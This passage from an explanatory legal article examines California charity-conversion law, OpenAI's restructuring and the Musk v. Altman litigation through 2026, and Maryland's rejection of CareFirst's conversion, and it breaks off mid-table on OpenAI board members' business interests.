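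Thomas Silk, a San Francisco nonprofit lawyer, gives the best account of the drafting in *Rational Exuberance* (2005). He writes that Attorney General Bill Lockyer's staff produced the first drafts in the fall of 2003 by combining a state version of Sarbanes-Oxley with stricter rules on soliciting donations. Ljung's *Eyeing nonprofits* attributed the Act to the "trickle-down effect" of the federal law and to California's own nonprofit scandals. Similar bills appeared in other states at about the same time, which suggests a national cause. Ropes & Gray's *California Adopts the Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004* (2004) named Massachusetts and New York as other early movers.

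California copied only parts of Sarbanes-Oxley. FindLaw's *New Bill Would Affect the Governance of Nonprofits* found that, unlike the federal law, California's did not require charities to rotate their auditors or to have their top executives certify the accounts. An early draft of the bill barred audit firms from doing almost any other work for the same charity. Allen's *Hot stuff* reported that accountants persuaded the bill's author to replace this ban with the federal independence standards.

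Lockyer's office told reporters that the five-day deposit rule was a response to its investigation of Aaron Tonken, a Hollywood fundraiser, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *California Regulator Proposes Charity Rules* (2004). Lockyer sued Tonken in March 2003, alleging that he had diverted donations to bank accounts he controlled. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Files Fraud Suit to Shut down Hollywood Fundraiser* (2003), Tonken refused to account for more than $1.5 million from six charity events.

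Lockyer also reported that commercial fundraisers ran 573 campaigns in 2002 and raised $211.3 million, of which charities received $98.79 million, or about 47%. The average campaign gave its charity only 38% of the money raised, and a quarter of campaigns gave 15% or less. The California Attorney General presented the bill as a response to concerns about such fundraising.

Neither Silk's history of the bill nor Lockyer's March 2004 case for it mentions conversions. The Act itself has no rules on selling a charity's business, valuing it or setting up a foundation with the proceeds, and it exempts hospitals from the audit requirement. Conversions may have added to a general distrust of charity boards, but the record does not support calling them a cause of the Act.

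### Costs and effects

The main dispute over the bill was about the cost of audits to small charities. Lockyer's early drafts required an audit from any charity with revenue above $250,000. The California Association of Nonprofits objected that an audit cost $7,000 to $14,000, or about 3% to 6% of the income of a charity at that threshold. Senator Byron Sher introduced the bill in February 2004 with a threshold of $500,000. Lockyer's spokesman said that this would cover only 9,617 of the 87,995 charities then registered and would exempt small ones. Witnesses still complained about audit fees at a Senate hearing a month later, and Sher agreed during the hearing to raise the threshold to $2 million. The same fees would be less than 1% of income at that level, although larger charities usually pay more for an audit.

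The higher threshold resolved most of the complaint about cost. Some charities also worried that they could not find enough financially skilled directors for separate finance and audit committees, but the Act lets people who aren't directors serve. Small charities still have to follow the pay and fundraising rules. The Orange County Business Journal's *Sarbanes for Nonprofits* reported that when Schwarzenegger signed the bill, he warned that he would recommend changes if it created too much bureaucracy.

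Florence Green, who led the association, had a second objection, which the higher threshold did not address. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that "all the groups that get into trouble" had already had audits, and that the state should spend money on enforcing existing fraud laws. Lockyer's spokesman replied that the office used its money efficiently and would not get more, given the state's budget. Manzo, writing for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog that wanted stronger regulation, also found little to praise in the bill.

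The main study of the Act's effects, Neely's *The Impact of Regulation on the U.S. Nonprofit Sector* (2011), gives Green some support. It compares figures from 2003 and 2005, before and after the Act took effect, for 1,077 California charities that had to comply. Their average revenue was $13 million. Neely judged the quality of their financial reports by counting how many correctly reported fundraising expenses, the use of professional fundraisers and executive pay.

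In The Philanthropist's *How We Account* (2013), Neely detected no improvement in reporting that he could attribute to the Act, and no increase in donations. Executive pay rose, though by less than at US nonprofits generally, and median accounting fees rose by about 15%. The Act made the most difference to charities that had not been audited before, which were probably a minority of his sample. In a national survey he cites, 67% of nonprofits had had an outside audit within the previous two years, as had 97% of those spending more than $40 million a year.

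The study covers only the first year, and the attorney general applied the audit rule only to fiscal years ending on or after 30 June 2005. Neely acknowledges that benefits could have come later and that he could not measure misconduct that the Act prevented. The Act also may not have caused all of the increase in fees. Sarbanes-Oxley raised public companies' demand for accountants, and Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* describes research finding that private companies then cut back on accountants' reports.

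The Act also affected some charities that its audit rule did not cover, which Neely did not study. Silk describes a family foundation with $50 million in assets whose new chair learned that it was exempt. She did not want to defend a policy that made much smaller charities pay for audits, and the board voted to have the foundation's accounts audited every year and to publish them.

### Two charities compared

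A food bank that raises $3 million a year from private donors has to comply with the whole Act. If half that money came from government grants it had to account for, it would fall below the threshold and would not need an audit or an audit committee.

A charity can also control a company worth billions, as Blue Cross of California did with WellPoint. The charity does not report the company's sales as revenue on its own tax return. If the company pays no dividends and the charity sells no shares, the charity may report revenue of only $1 million and therefore have fewer duties than the food bank.

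| Duty | Food bank with $3 million in private donations | Charity with $1 million in revenue that controls a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Register and file reports | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Yes | No |
| Audit committee | Yes | No |
| Publish audited statements | Yes | Only if it has an audit anyway |
| Board approval of top two officers' pay | Yes | Yes |
| Written contracts with commercial fundraisers | If it hires any | If it hires any |

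Suppose the second charity has its accounts audited anyway, and its fiscal year is the calendar year. In January its board starts planning to give up control of the company, and the deal closes in October. The audited statements covering the deal are not due until the end of the following September, eleven months after closing. The previous year's statements come out sooner, and a note in them might mention the deal if the parties signed an agreement before the auditor finished.

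The statements would show the charity's cash, debts and past dealings with the company. They would not show the value of controlling the company, because accounts generally carry a controlled business at book value, which can be far below what a buyer would pay. They also would not show why the directors favoured the plan or whether managers expected stock options from it. If the charity had an audit committee under the Act, a director with a large stake in the company could not sit on it while the company did business with the charity, but the Act would not stop that director from voting on the restructuring.

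The attorney general would have to rely on the notice rules, a tip or press reports to learn of the plan in time to act. The charity's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether the deal involved enough of its assets to require notice.

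## Deciding whether a restructuring needs review and who can challenge it

When a regulator learns of a planned restructuring, it has to decide whether the plan legally counts as a conversion. In California, the answer depends largely on what the charity does. A nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's consent to transfer even part of its business, and a nonprofit health plan needs approval from a different official. Most other charities, including OpenAI, only have to give notice, and only when they dispose of nearly all their assets.

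### Three triggers in California law

The hospital law, sections 5914 to 5926 of California's *Corporations Code*, covers transfers of control as well as sales. Even replacing board members counts as a transfer if it shifts voting control. Since 2018 the attorney general has had 90 days to decide instead of 60. The attorney general's *Attorney General Regulations Regarding Administrative Enforcement of the Supervision of Trustees* sets thresholds low enough that the sale of any general acute care hospital qualifies.

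For health plans, the California Legislature's *2009 California Health and Safety Code* (2009) distinguishes a "conversion" from a "restructuring". A plan converts when it changes from nonprofit to for-profit status, and it must then set aside its full fair market value for charity. A plan restructures when it moves a substantial amount of its assets to a business but stays nonprofit, and it must then set aside the fair value of the part it moved. Blue Cross of California avoided payment in 1993 by arguing that it was only restructuring. Under this law, that argument would have changed the amount it owed, but it would still have had to pay.

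The health plan law exempts some deals with subsidiaries and joint ventures. For example, a plan's investment in a wholly owned subsidiary can be exempt if no individual profits from the investment, no officer or director has a conflicting financial interest, and the subsidiary advances the plan's charitable purpose. The director of the state department that regulates health plans must approve the exemption in writing beforehand and publish a notice of the application. This article of the law was still in the California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023).

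Other charities come under California's *Corporations Code section 5913*, which requires them to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before selling, exchanging or transferring all or substantially all of their assets. The section does not require consent, so an attorney general who objects to the deal has to negotiate or go to court. Under *Corporations Code section 6010*, however, a charity needs the attorney general's written consent to merge with a business. It may only need to give notice if it transfers all its assets to that business instead.

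| | Hospitals | Health plans | Most other charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Disposing of a material amount of assets, or transferring control over them | Becoming for-profit, or moving a substantial amount of assets to a business | Disposing of all or substantially all assets |
| Size test | More than 20% of the value of the nonprofit's health facilities, a facility worth over $3 million, or any general acute care hospital | The director decides | 75% of the value of all assets |
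| Deals made in steps | Count as one if the nonprofit designed them to avoid review | The director may combine them | Count as one if they are related |
| What the charity needs | The attorney general's written consent | The director's approval | 20 days' notice |

### How a gradual transfer escapes a test for a single sale

A charity can easily avoid a test based on the size of one deal by splitting the transfer into several. Suppose a charity with $100 million in assets transfers $50 million to a company one year and $30 million the next. The first transfer is 50% of its assets and the second is 60% of what remains, so neither reaches a 75% threshold, although the charity has transferred 80% of its original assets.

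The California Attorney General's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* regulations treat related transactions as one. Officials consider whether the same parties took part, whether one deal depended on another and whether the charity had begun to wind down. They can calculate the 75% threshold using the book or market value of the charity's assets at any time in the six months before the notice. The hospital rule, which is at least as old as the California Department of Justice's *Amendment of Health Facility Transaction Regulations* (2015), is narrower. It applies only where the nonprofit meant to avoid review, which is hard to prove if each step had its own business reason.

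A newer notice rule for health care deals has the longest look-back period. HCAI, California's health care data agency, combines related transactions from the previous ten years to decide whether a deal is large enough to report. The advocates' model act had proposed five years.

Adding up sales does not catch every gradual transfer. Suppose a charity puts its whole $100 million business into a subsidiary and takes all the shares in return. It has to give notice, but an official may see little to object to, since the charity still owns everything. Over several years, the subsidiary issues new shares to investors and staff until the charity holds a quarter of the company, though the charity has sold nothing. If the charity then gives up its right to choose the directors, it loses control, which may not appear on its balance sheet. The hospital law covers that last step because it has a separate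 trigger for control. The general notice rule covers it only if control counts as an asset and is worth enough to require notice.

### OpenAI's steps from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, incorporated in Delaware as OpenAI, Inc. and operating in California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

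In 2019 the board set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says computing power had become too expensive to fund with donations, so the new company would sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. The company would cap the returns on those stakes, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The letter says the nonprofit transferred "certain assets" to the company in exchange for a capped stake, and that an independent valuation found the stake matched the assets' fair market value.

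The 2019 transfer best fits the ordinary meaning of a conversion, because it moved a charity's assets into a business with private investors. If OpenAI had been a health plan, it would have needed approval before any transfer of substantial size. The exemption for wholly owned subsidiaries would not have applied, since outsiders were to hold stakes, and the joint-venture exemption has its own test for directors' conflicts of interest. As an ordinary charity, OpenAI had to give notice at most, and perhaps not even that. The "certain assets" it transferred may have been less than substantially all of its assets, and the 75% definition may not have existed in 2019. It is also unclear whether section 5913 applied to a Delaware corporation, whereas the hospital statute expressly names out-of-state nonprofits.

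OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had announced the change publicly and reported it to the attorney general. The filing they cited is an annual registration renewal dated 30 November 2020, about 20 months after the announcement.

Microsoft went on to invest $13 billion in the for-profit, including $10 billion in a 2023 deal. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, says this deal removed the profit caps. OpenAI wrote in a May 2025 letter that the capped-profit company was still in place.

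In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that the nonprofit's board would lose its controlling power and receive a valuable equity stake in return. OpenAI's lawyers later said that the existing structure had put off many potential investors, and that those who invested had made near-term changes a condition. The plan would have triggered a hospital-style law at once because it moved control of the whole business.

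On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would still appoint the new corporation's directors and could remove them. The company credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, while the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. State officials changed the plan before any statute had forced OpenAI to ask for consent.

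Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers argued that its plan no longer involved a conversion, because the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit and keep control. They were answering a petition in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had compared OpenAI to the health insurers and hospitals of the 1990s. The lawyers said those earlier cases rested on section 5914, which covers only health facilities. They were right about the section's scope, but the petition did not need it, because several states had recovered money from Blue Cross plans under general charity law.

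The letter's description of the deal also weakens its case for a light review. It describes the nonprofit's charitable assets as "principally" its capped and residual stakes in the for-profit, and says the nonprofit would exchange those stakes for shares in the new corporation. An exchange of a charity's principal assets comes very close to fitting the wording of the general notice rule, whether or not the deal is called a conversion.

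The recapitalization went ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation, through a special class of shares, and it owns about a quarter of the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which the attorney general agreed not to object, subject to certain terms, records that OpenAI gave notice on 10 and 13 October. A deputy signed for him on 27 October, 17 days after the first notice. The review had started before the notice, as the two sides had been talking since at least the spring.

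### Delaware's claim and California's

Two states had grounds to review these plans. Delaware had them because OpenAI had incorporated there. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom Delaware's announcement identified in this case as "all of humanity". She opened her review on 9 October 2024 after news reports of OpenAI's intentions, two months before OpenAI announced its plan. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, and issued a "statement of no objection" on 28 October 2025.

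California's claim to oversight rests on where the assets are and where the charity works. *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in the state. The 2025 memorandum lists OpenAI among the out-of-state nonprofits subject to the state's supervision law.

The extent of California's power was never settled. In corporate law, the "internal affairs" doctrine generally leaves relations between a corporation and its directors to the law of the state where it was formed. The petitioners argued that the doctrine did not apply to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers declined to debate that point, or the choice between Delaware and California law, while talks with both offices were going well. In practice, the memorandum leaves the directors' duties under Delaware law and sends disputes over the memorandum itself to the Superior Court in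 San Francisco. OpenAI accepted being described as a charity under California's supervision, but the parties agreed that the terms would not decide anyone's rights in other transactions or lawsuits.

The two offices worked together and obtained largely similar commitments, although dual review can let a company play one regulator against the other or satisfy only the one that asks for less. They had less power than a hospital regulator has. Neither announced a formal consent, and each would probably have had to sue to stop the deal.

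### Private parties and the attorney general's permission

OpenAI's critics had very different motives. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2024 and urged him to stop the restructuring. Meta argued that startups would otherwise enjoy nonprofit tax status until they began to make money. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been pressing him too. The petitioners of April 2025 wanted him to value OpenAI's charitable assets and give them to independent charities, but neither they nor the other critics could compel him to act.

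An outsider can sue in two main ways. They can show a special interest of their own, such as a gift made on stated conditions, or they can become a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue on the state's behalf. Even then, the attorney general may have to take part, because California's *Government Code section 12591* bars courts from changing or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

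Musk, who helped found OpenAI and was its best-known early donor, left its board in February 2018. He sued in federal court in August 2024 and later applied for relator status with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. The attorney general's office refused. OpenAI submitted the refusal to the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), which gives 14 April 2025 as the date of service.

The attorney general's reasons had more to do with the applicants than with OpenAI. Supervising deputy attorney general Caitlin Noble wrote that the suit did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She explained that a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome, and that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use. He had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit two months earlier.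 MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that Musk asked the office to reconsider and that Noble answered in June that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration".

The refusal was reasonable, because the head of a competing AI company is poorly placed to represent the public. But it did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing, and Bonta's own review was still under way.

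### Musk v. Altman

Without the state's permission, Musk had to rely on his position as a donor. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered his request to block the restructuring before trial. According to Fortune (2025), she thought the case depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning a binding agreement that OpenAI would use the money for a particular purpose. If they had, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", and she indicated she would be inclined to stop the plan. If they had not, Musk had no standing, the legal right to bring the case. There was evidence for both conclusions, and she did not block the plan.

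In January 2026, the judge upheld Musk's standing for a second time. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, pointing out that Musk had given his money through an intermediary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge rejected this argument. She noted Musk's claim that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. The order, as FindLaw reproduces it, let the claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment go forward without deciding whether they were true.

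Reports differ on how much he gave. In 2025, Fortune put the amount at around $45 million, while accounts of the later ruling and the trial use $38 million.

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had helped them. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before nine jurors, whose verdict the judge would treat as advisory.

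Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had promised him a nonprofit, then moved its staff and intellectual property into a company that made insiders rich. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. The defence answered that Musk's gifts were too loosely worded to create a trust, that OpenAI had spent them years ago, and that he had sued to hurt a competitor after failing to get control of the company. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the defence also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit, then worth roughly $200 billion.

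On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to choose between these accounts. The judge accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, from the bench. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that a short written ruling would follow.

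The time limit for breach of charitable trust was three years. The American Bazaar listed the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for that claim, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The first date is exactly three years before Musk filed the suit. The second implies a two-year limit, and the third suggests that he brought the claim against Microsoft in November 2024. OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk complained of came before these dates.

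OpenAI presented evidence that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion deal, or at least that he had not known of it until then. The judge had twice refused to decide the issue herself because the answer depended on disputed facts.

The jurors answered only questions about time limits on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). No jury or judge has ruled on whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether anyone unjustly profited. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be stories rather than facts. Savitt is right that the jurors must have rejected Musk's version of when the harm happened or when he learned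 of it. He goes too far if he means that they cleared OpenAI of taking charitable assets, because a claim filed too late can still be correct.

Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman's (2026) *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date of a breach is a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn those findings. If he won, the case would probably return to the trial court, and OpenAI could still argue that there was never a trust. Musk had asked the court to award as much as $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo the for-profit structure. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he wanted Altman removed from the board.

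### Time limits when a conversion takes years

Time limits protect people from having to defend old decisions after memories fade and documents disappear. They also let investors and employees rely on a structure that nobody challenged when it was new. Both reasons apply to OpenAI, which raised billions of dollars on the basis of its 2019 arrangement.

However, a short time limit on lawsuits is hard on donors when a conversion happens slowly. In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled its company, had an independent valuation of what it transferred, and was entitled to all profits above the caps, so a court might well have found no harm yet if a donor had sued. When OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control more than five years later, it was too late to sue over the 2019 transfer.

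Courts could start the time limit for suing at several points. Starting it at the first transfer gives everyone certainty but forces donors to sue over what might happen. Starting it at the last step would let a donor wait for years, watch the company succeed and then demand a share of it, which is what OpenAI accused Musk of doing. Courts could instead give each step its own time limit, so that a donor could challenge a surrender of control in 2025 even if it was too late to challenge the transfer in 2019. That seems the fairest rule, although it would let the charity recover only what it lost in the later step. The rules that combine related deals don't solve this problem, because they determine only when a charity must notify the state.

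California gives its attorney general much longer to sue than it gives a donor. Under *Government Code section 12596*, the state has ten years from the time a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. A bill before the California Legislature (2015) proposed the same limit for other kinds of charity enforcement, and the current section includes them. If a claim over OpenAI's first transfer arose in March 2019, the state could bring it until about March 2029. The limit for a self-dealing claim drops to two years once a charity tells the attorney general about a deal in which a director has a personal interest.

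The attorney general is therefore the only party who clearly still has time to challenge the 2019 transfer in a California court. The 2025 memorandum makes such a suit unlikely, because he agreed not to object to the recapitalization that replaced the 2019 structure. But it does not rule one out, because he relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete when he made that promise, and he expressly reserved all his rights.

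## Examining how the board reached its decision

A regulator with the power to approve a conversion also has to examine how the directors decided on it. Minutes, consultants' slides and lawyers' bills can show whether the board asked if it needed to convert, what alternatives it considered, how it chose the buyer and who stood to gain.

Maryland conducted an unusually detailed inquiry of this kind into CareFirst, the parent of the Maryland, Delaware and District of Columbia Blue Cross plans. In January 2002, CareFirst applied to convert to a for-profit company and be sold to WellPoint, by then a national insurer. WellPoint offered $1.3 billion, at least $450 million of it in cash and the rest in shares. A year later it raised the offer to $1.37 billion, all in cash. Steven Larsen, the state's insurance commissioner, took more than 100 hours of testimony and obtained 85,000 pages of documents.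 He rejected the application, and his report for the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) explains why.

### The tests in Maryland law

Under Maryland's conversion statute, a deal fails unless the parties have taken steps to protect the charitable assets, send their fair value to a state health foundation and keep them out of the hands of officers and directors. A deal also fails if officers or directors gain from it, except through pay for continuing to work for the buyer. The regulator must then weigh other factors, including the board's diligence in deciding to sell, choosing the buyer and negotiating terms, its use of experts, and whether everyone involved disclosed conflicts of interest.

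CareFirst's side relied on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted with care and do not second-guess their decisions. William Jews, the chief executive, defended the executives' bonuses by saying, "It was proper to rely on our experts." Larsen replied that the rule protects directors from personal liability but does not bind a regulator applying a statute. For example, an insurer that pays claims late cannot excuse itself by showing that it hired consultants to design its payment system.

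The two sides also disagreed about whether the board had to take the highest bid. Under Delaware's *Revlon* rule, directors who sell control of a business must get the best price for its shareholders. CareFirst's law firm, Piper Rudnick, advised that no court had applied this rule to a nonprofit, so the board could also consider jobs and local communities. Jay Angoff, a consultant to Larsen, thought the rule applied once the board had decided to sell control. Larsen did not have to settle the question, because the statute already required fair value.

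### Whether CareFirst needed to convert

CareFirst argued that it needed capital and scale. Its competitors were consolidating, and as a nonprofit it could not sell shares to pay for acquisitions or new technology. Accenture, its strategy consultant, told the board in 1999 that meeting its growth goals mattered more than staying nonprofit. Its investment bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, agreed that carrying on alone was not viable. Even Angoff accepted that the directors had followed an elaborate planning process.

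The figures gave this argument little support. CareFirst had 43% to 46% of the Maryland market in 2001, and its nearest competitor had 16%. Most of the projected shortfall was money for buying other insurers. The bank's own estimates showed that, without acquisitions, CareFirst would have $306 million to $446 million to spare, counting what it could borrow. Larsen called the plan circular because CareFirst needed capital to grow and needed to grow to get capital. WellPoint had not promised any particular amount of capital. The Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 2003* (2003) report that CareFirst's profits rose 13% to $104 million in 2002, while its application was pending.

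The board also failed to ask some obvious questions. CareFirst was still merging the operations of its three plans. Its chairman, Daniel Altobello, believed this work was largely complete, but managers testified that it would cost tens of millions of dollars more. The directors never found out how other nonprofit Blue Cross plans stayed financially strong. The Maryland plan's charter called for coverage at "minimum cost and expense", but Larsen found no reference to this mission in thousands of pages of board papers.

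Larsen's case was weaker on the long term. He found that CareFirst would stay healthy for three to five years and called any forecast beyond that speculation, but CareFirst was mainly worried about competition after that period. A board can reasonably act before its company is in trouble, but this one had not established how a sale to WellPoint would address that competition.

### An auction that ended in a tie

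CareFirst invited bids from only two companies, WellPoint and Trigon, a for-profit Blue Cross company in Virginia. The Maryland Insurance Administration report gives enough detail to compare their offers:

| | Trigon | WellPoint |
|---|---|---|
| First bid | $1.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Did CareFirst's side press for more? | No | Yes, it called the bid "not competitive" |
| Final bid | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
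| CareFirst seats on the buyer's board | Five | One |
| Headquarters | Virginia | California, with a regional office in Maryland for at least two years |
| Merger payments to executives | Not agreed | Agreed in modified form |

A CareFirst executive admitted that the company wanted the two prices to be close, because this made it easier to compare the offers on other points. One of its bankers wrote in his notes, "how do we go about not choosing highest bidder?" Trigon's managers testified that they would have paid more. A losing bidder can say this without having to follow through, so the testimony doesn't prove that a higher offer was available, but CareFirst could have found out by asking.

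The reasons for preferring WellPoint kept changing. In March 2001 the board's handouts ranked Trigon ahead on two measures and WellPoint ahead on none. By April the rankings that favoured Trigon had disappeared or changed, and WellPoint, based in California, scored higher than Virginia-based Trigon for "Geographic Presence". William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, told the directors that a deal with Trigon could cost 2,000 jobs, a claim his staff's analysis did not support. CareFirst still reopened talks with Trigon that summer, but they stalled largely because Jews and Trigon's chief executive each expected to run the combined company.

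The board had no formal valuation when it invited bids, although one director had asked for one. The board later relied on its investment bank's opinion that the price was fair. The bank had negotiated that price and would earn $13 million if the sale closed but only about $750,000 if it didn't. Angoff noted that such fees were normal and that courts let directors rely on such opinions. Larsen faulted the directors for never weighing the bank's conflict of interest or considering a second opinion from a fully independent expert.

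William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, said the company was relying on the regulators to set the final price. Larsen rejected this argument too. A regulator's valuation can show that a price is too low, but its formulas may miss what a company is worth to a particular buyer, which competing bids can reveal.

### Payments to executives

CareFirst executives began planning for merger payments before the company had invited formal bids. In January 2001 its pay consultant drafted a letter to William Jews, the chief executive, suggesting merger awards of $8.6 million for him and $2.3 million for executive vice presidents. Piper Rudnick proposed paying bonuses only if the sale price beat a target set in advance. The board ignored this advice and approved the payments after the price negotiations.

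Estimates of these payments differ. Blackstone's *Valuation Report* (2003), which the investment firm prepared for Larsen, put management's potential compensation under the original deal at about $119.7 million, including $24.7 million in merger incentives. Larsen used $68 million, the amount WellPoint acknowledged it would otherwise have put toward the purchase price. The larger figure probably includes benefits the executives had already earned.

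Both bidders objected to the payments. Trigon's negotiator testified that he had called them "greedy, stupid and illegal", though a CareFirst executive disputed the wording. Leonard Schaeffer, WellPoint's chief executive, said he had thought they were inappropriate but had to accept them to buy the company. But Altobello testified that neither bidder had complained. Schaeffer's testimony is the most convincing, because he still wanted Larsen to approve the deal and his answer made approval less likely.

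The directors also had poor legal support. Piper Rudnick's written summary of their duties left out the statute's ban on officers taking charitable assets. One of the firm's lawyers called the omission inadvertent. Isaac Neuberger, who had once represented Jews in negotiating his employment contract with CareFirst, was now billing CareFirst for work on executive pay and talking to the bidders. At times he spoke to executives every day. Altobello did not know how deeply Neuberger was involved and agreed that the arrangement was not good practice.

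In January 2003 the parties dropped the merger incentives and raised the price by roughly the $68 million in dispute. They kept a retention bonus worth three times Jews's base salary, payable after two years at WellPoint or earlier if the company dismissed him without cause. Larsen ruled that the executives' retention bonuses still broke the law. He allowed only reasonable pay for work actually done, and he expected CareFirst to prove that no other money had come out of the price. His benchmark was a federal tax rule under which a payout on a change of control is presumed unreasonable if it exceeds three times an executive's average base salary over five years.

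Larsen concluded that enriching the executives was an important motive for the sale and perhaps the main one, though his refusal did not depend on it. He inferred the motive from the board's shifting explanations and its insistence on the bonuses, but conceded that he could not reconcile all the evidence about jobs.

### The refusal and the new board

Larsen rejected the deal on 5 March 2003. He found the price below fair value and the retention bonuses unlawful, and either finding required him to refuse. He also held that the board's neglect of its mission alone justified refusal. WellPoint decided not to appeal, according to ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003). Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) called the ruling an important precedent for other states.

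Legislators then passed a law, signed on 22 May, that banned CareFirst from converting for five years, wrote a duty to provide affordable insurance into its mission, limited executive pay and set up a committee to help replace its 12 Maryland directors. The national Blue Cross association responded that so much state control ended CareFirst's right to use the brand, and lawsuits followed in several courts.

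A settlement on 6 June kept the brand and most of the law. *Legislative Report of the Maryland Insurance Administration on MIA Order No.: 2003-02-032* (Redmer, 2003), by Larsen's successor, describes the settlement. Five of the Maryland directors would leave on 1 January 2004 and the other seven by July. The commissioner gave up the power to approve the company's pay guidelines in advance but could still block pay that exceeded them. Redmer also announced civil charges against Altobello, Jews and another executive, including an allegation that Jews and the other executive had misrepresented the bidders' rankings to the board.

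Regulators continued to disagree after the settlement. Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003) reported that the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner told CareFirst in October to ignore the Maryland law, because he wanted the District to control its own plan.

Problems with executive pay continued under the new directors. In 2008 another Maryland commissioner allowed only half of a payment of nearly $18 million to William Jews, CareFirst's former chief executive, the Insurance Journal (2008) reported. The Maryland Insurance Administration found that the board had never evaluated Jews's performance in the failed conversion or adopted guidelines on payments to departing executives.

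### What is known about OpenAI's board

Much less public evidence exists about how OpenAI's directors reached their decision. Delaware and California announced terms for the 2025 recapitalization but no findings on the board's deliberations. Most of what is known about the business interests of OpenAI's leaders comes from the press and from Musk's trial in 2026.

OpenAI had a more concrete case for needing capital than CareFirst did, because investors had already made their money conditional on a new structure. Those conditions do not show how carefully the board considered alternatives. The board dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control only after talks with the two attorneys general. CareFirst's auction is a poor comparison for OpenAI's final plan, because that plan did not sell control to an outside buyer.

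Sam Altman, the chief executive, says he has no direct stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed in court an indirect stake through the startup investor Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, the president, disclosed a stake worth nearly $30 billion.

Both men also own parts of companies that do business with OpenAI. A trial exhibit listed Altman's holdings in nine such companies at the end of 2025. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reported they included $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion power company. Outlook Business also names the payments company Stripe and the chipmaker Cerebras. The American Bazaar reported that Brockman told the court he had stakes in Helion and Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board during the recapitalization, also ran Sierra,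 which sells customer service software built partly on OpenAI's models.

The exhibit proves that Altman had these interests, not that they affected OpenAI's decisions. The dealings also came at different times:

| Dealing | Timing | What is documented | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's share of Altman's family office | Years before the recapitalization | Altman gave it to him as compensation | It made Brockman loyal to Altman |
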